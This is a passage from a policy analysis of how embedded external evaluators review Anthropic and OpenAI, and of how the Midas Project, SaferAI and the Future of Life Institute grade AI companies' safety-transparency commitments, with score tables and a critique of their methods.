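METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of the five. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

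OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

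A compliance review depends heavily on conversations with staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team skipped a required test, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are unclear, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, though it can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

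There are also doubts about the evaluators' independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for a separate evaluation while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. This second objection is harder to answer, because METR could change offices and recruit more widely but would still need Anthropic's invitation under a voluntary arrangement.

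Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. This is more of a problem for judging whether a model is safe than for checking compliance, because an evaluator can establish whether and when a required test took place without a settled science of AI risk. Yet none of OpenAI's four assessments is mainly about whether the company follows its Preparedness Framework.

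Evaluators who stay for only a few weeks will also miss much of what happens. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### What stays private

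In November 2026, within its first months of deeper access, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. Either exception in commitment VII might cover the redactions. The public can't judge whether they were proportionate, but it knows about them because METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic made them.

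The same access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the speedup had reached a factor of 2, which was the point that mattered most. Nobody outside would have known this if METR had not read both versions and been allowed to describe the difference.

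Outsiders usually know even less about what companies show governments. The public learned when UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google eventually told a reporter. If Google had also given CAISI a full account of its biological and hacking tests, and neither had mentioned it, Google would have kept its promise of private disclosure under commitment VII but received no credit, because the public record would look the same as if it had given CAISI nothing.

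## How outside graders scored the companies

Three non-profits have graded the companies based on their documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025. SaferAI, a French AI risk management organisation, scored the twelve published frameworks late that year. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their wider safety practices and released the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. None of the three set out to grade Outcome 3 by itself, so their overall grades can mislead anyone who wants to know how open a company is.

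### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing a framework, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every component of the Seoul promise in public. Six received an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

Meta published its document on time but was still among the ten companies that did not pass, alongside xAI and Mistral. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, though it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons and hacking. The tracker's author also doubted whether a framework with a large escape clause should count. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and Meta limited its protection against hacking to what was "commercially practicable".

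Thresholds and safeguards belong to Outcome 1. The Midas Project's announcement summed up the pledge as a promise to adopt "red line" policies for evaluating risk and didn't mention private sharing or the role of outsiders. The tracker presents its grades as one opinionated take on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Several of the frameworks were less than three weeks old, and there was hardly any evidence of implementation yet for Meta, G42 or Microsoft. Still, the Midas Project is the only one of the three graders that measured companies against the Seoul promise itself, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites the tracker in its account of the pledge.

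### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI took its criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divided them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers scored only the frameworks and ignored model cards and research papers. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment while a model card records what happened once, and that counting every document would favour large companies that publish a lot. Excluding the other documents makes the comparison fairer but removes most of the evidence on commitment VII.

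Google DeepMind's score for transparency of test results shows how the method works. SaferAI looked mainly for two promises: to notify the authorities promptly if a model crosses a warning threshold, and to publish all assessments of risks and safeguards. Google wrote that it would "aim to" inform governments in certain cases, and it did not commit to publishing results. SaferAI gave it 50%, on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. This counts for 85% of the transparency score. The other 15% depends on whether the company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently, and Google scored 0% on that. The total is 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 0% = 42.5%, which SaferAI rounds to 43%.

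A stricter reader might have given Google 25%, since "aim to" commits it to little. SaferAI concedes that reasonable evaluators could disagree over ambiguous wording. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it. The team also published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so companies can see why they received their scores.

| Company | Transparency of test results | Outside audit | Sharing with governments and industry | Overall |
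|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | 75% | 90% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 50% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 21% | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 50% | 75% | 18% |
| xAI | 21% | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 43% | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
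| Cohere | 43% | 25% | 25% | 8% |

Anthropic scores highest on sharing test results because it specifies who will receive what, from summaries for the public to full reports for its board. But all twelve companies scored 0% on the promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since given METR a right to publish without a veto, but in a separate arrangement made more than a year after it issued the framework that SaferAI scored.

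G42's 90% for outside audit looks too high. SaferAI credits the company with annual external audits of compliance, but in a passage that SaferAI quotes under another criterion, G42 leaves compliance to internal auditors. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's 75% is for a compliance review by outsiders, which is closer to the last part of commitment VIII.

OpenAI scored 10% for sharing with governments because its framework mentions working with governments and industry bodies but doesn't specify what the company would tell them. OpenAI had been giving CAISI access to its models since 2024, but SaferAI didn't count this because it scored only the framework.

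These three columns barely affect a company's overall score. Under SaferAI's weights, transparency of test results makes up 1.25% of the total and outside audit 2.5%. Sharing with governments and industry makes up another 1.25%, as one of three equal parts of a broader transparency score. A company that went from zero to full marks in all three columns would gain five percentage points. G42 could therefore rank third overall while promising the public very little about its test results.

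### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and SaferAI also compared the versions. It found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, including several about openness.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI may give qualified outsiders or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", which the August version changed to "may notify". xAI removed its specific capability thresholds too, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils involved in safety decisions, but version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no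 longer tell which body is responsible.

SaferAI acknowledges that a company may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Unless the company gives its reasons, outsiders can't tell such cases from a retreat. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, which was arguably a larger change than any of these changes, but SaferAI notes that Anthropic explained it publicly at length.

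The researchers acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its conduct, so their scores may be too low for a company with good practices and a thin framework, and too high for one that promises a lot and does little. xAI received 75% for telling the public about its risks, although SaferAI points out that the company released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

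### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their promises. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also answered a questionnaire. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded each company in each domain, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot trace how a grade was reached, as they can with SaferAI's published reasons.

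Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and did not include Mistral.

| Company | Seoul signatory? | Information Sharing, December 2025 | Information Sharing, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | A- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | B | B- | C |
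| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | B- | C |
| Meta | Yes | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | C- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D+ | D | D- |
| xAI | Yes | C | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | C- | D- | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | D- | F |

The top three companies each got their best grade in Information Sharing. Among the lower-ranked companies, signing the Seoul commitments made no visible difference. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, got the same grade as xAI and Z.ai, which did, and DeepSeek, another non-signatory, got the same grade as Mistral, a signatory.

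Six of the eight companies graded in both editions received a lower grade for Information Sharing in July than in December. The institute added no new indicators to this domain, so new criteria don't explain the lower grades. Differences in how experts weighed the same evidence could easily explain the drops at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were only a third of a letter, but are less likely to explain xAI's drop from C to D.

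Only two of the domain's ten indicators directly address matters in Outcome 3. One concerns the Seoul commitments, and the other covers reports of serious incidents and notifications to governments. The rest include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed the EU Code of Practice, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could score better on several of these without disclosing more about how it tests its models.

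The Seoul indicator records only whether a company signed and whether it has published and implemented a framework, and the institute relies partly on the company's own account for this. It doesn't record whether the company explained how outsiders take part in judging its risks, as commitment VIII requires. Other parts of the index include evidence on that. For example, testing by outsiders before release counts towards Risk Assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+. The panel placed OpenAI slightly ahead there, partly because it works with a range of outside testers.

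OpenAI answered in the questionnaire that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. The index recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI's answer is consistent with SaferAI's low score for the company on sharing with governments, and is stronger evidence because it came from the company itself.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another of the panel's findings, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near a danger threshold. That criticism is serious, but it concerns Outcome 1. It helps explain why Anthropic got a B+ for Information Sharing but only a C+ overall.

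### Where the graders agree

Anthropic came first in all three assessments, and OpenAI came second in both SaferAI's study and the index. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would provide, because two of the graders share a method. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from the July 2025 edition of the index, uses the same headings and weights as SaferAI, including 40% for known risks and 20% for unknown ones. The 2026 index still divides its Safety Frameworks domain into SaferAI's four parts. If those criteria favour the way Anthropic and OpenAI write their policies, both assessments will favour the two companies.

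Whether Meta or Google DeepMind scored higher depended on what the grader counted. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework described its threat scenarios in more detail and Google's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's panel, which also considered research and model cards, gave Google a C and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Grades based on broader evidence are a better guide to commitment VII because it concerns conduct.

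All three graders found large gaps in what companies disclose, but disclosure was not the weakest area. In SaferAI's study, the median score for transparency of test results works out to 32%, compared with an overall median of 18%. The median for allowing outside audits was 10%.

No grader could see what companies share privately. SaferAI scored companies' promises to inform governments, and the Future of Life Institute could ask companies about their practices, but neither method shows whether a particular report reached a particular agency.

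### Whether the standards were too high

SaferAI grades companies partly on practices they never promised in Seoul, so a company could fairly object to a low score. One criterion is whether a company defines its tolerable level of risk as probability multiplied by severity, and all twelve companies scored 0% on it. Another is whether a company has an executive risk officer, for which the median score was also 0%. The Seoul text requires thresholds and clear responsibilities, but neither of these specific arrangements, so an overall score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. SaferAI calls its own standard aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

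SaferAI replies that much higher scores are already possible, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is a good answer for practices such as risk committees and audits, which other industries have used for decades. It is less convincing for the 16 of 65 criteria on which the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as leading in model capabilities. SaferAI acknowledges that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

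The objection is much weaker for publishing test results and informing governments, because the companies promised to do both in commitment VII, subject to its exceptions. It is stronger for outside audit, because SaferAI gives marks for promising to involve outsiders, while commitment VIII only requires companies to explain whether and how they do. NVIDIA scored 0%, and would have scored the same if it had met the last part of VIII by stating that no outsider checks its compliance.
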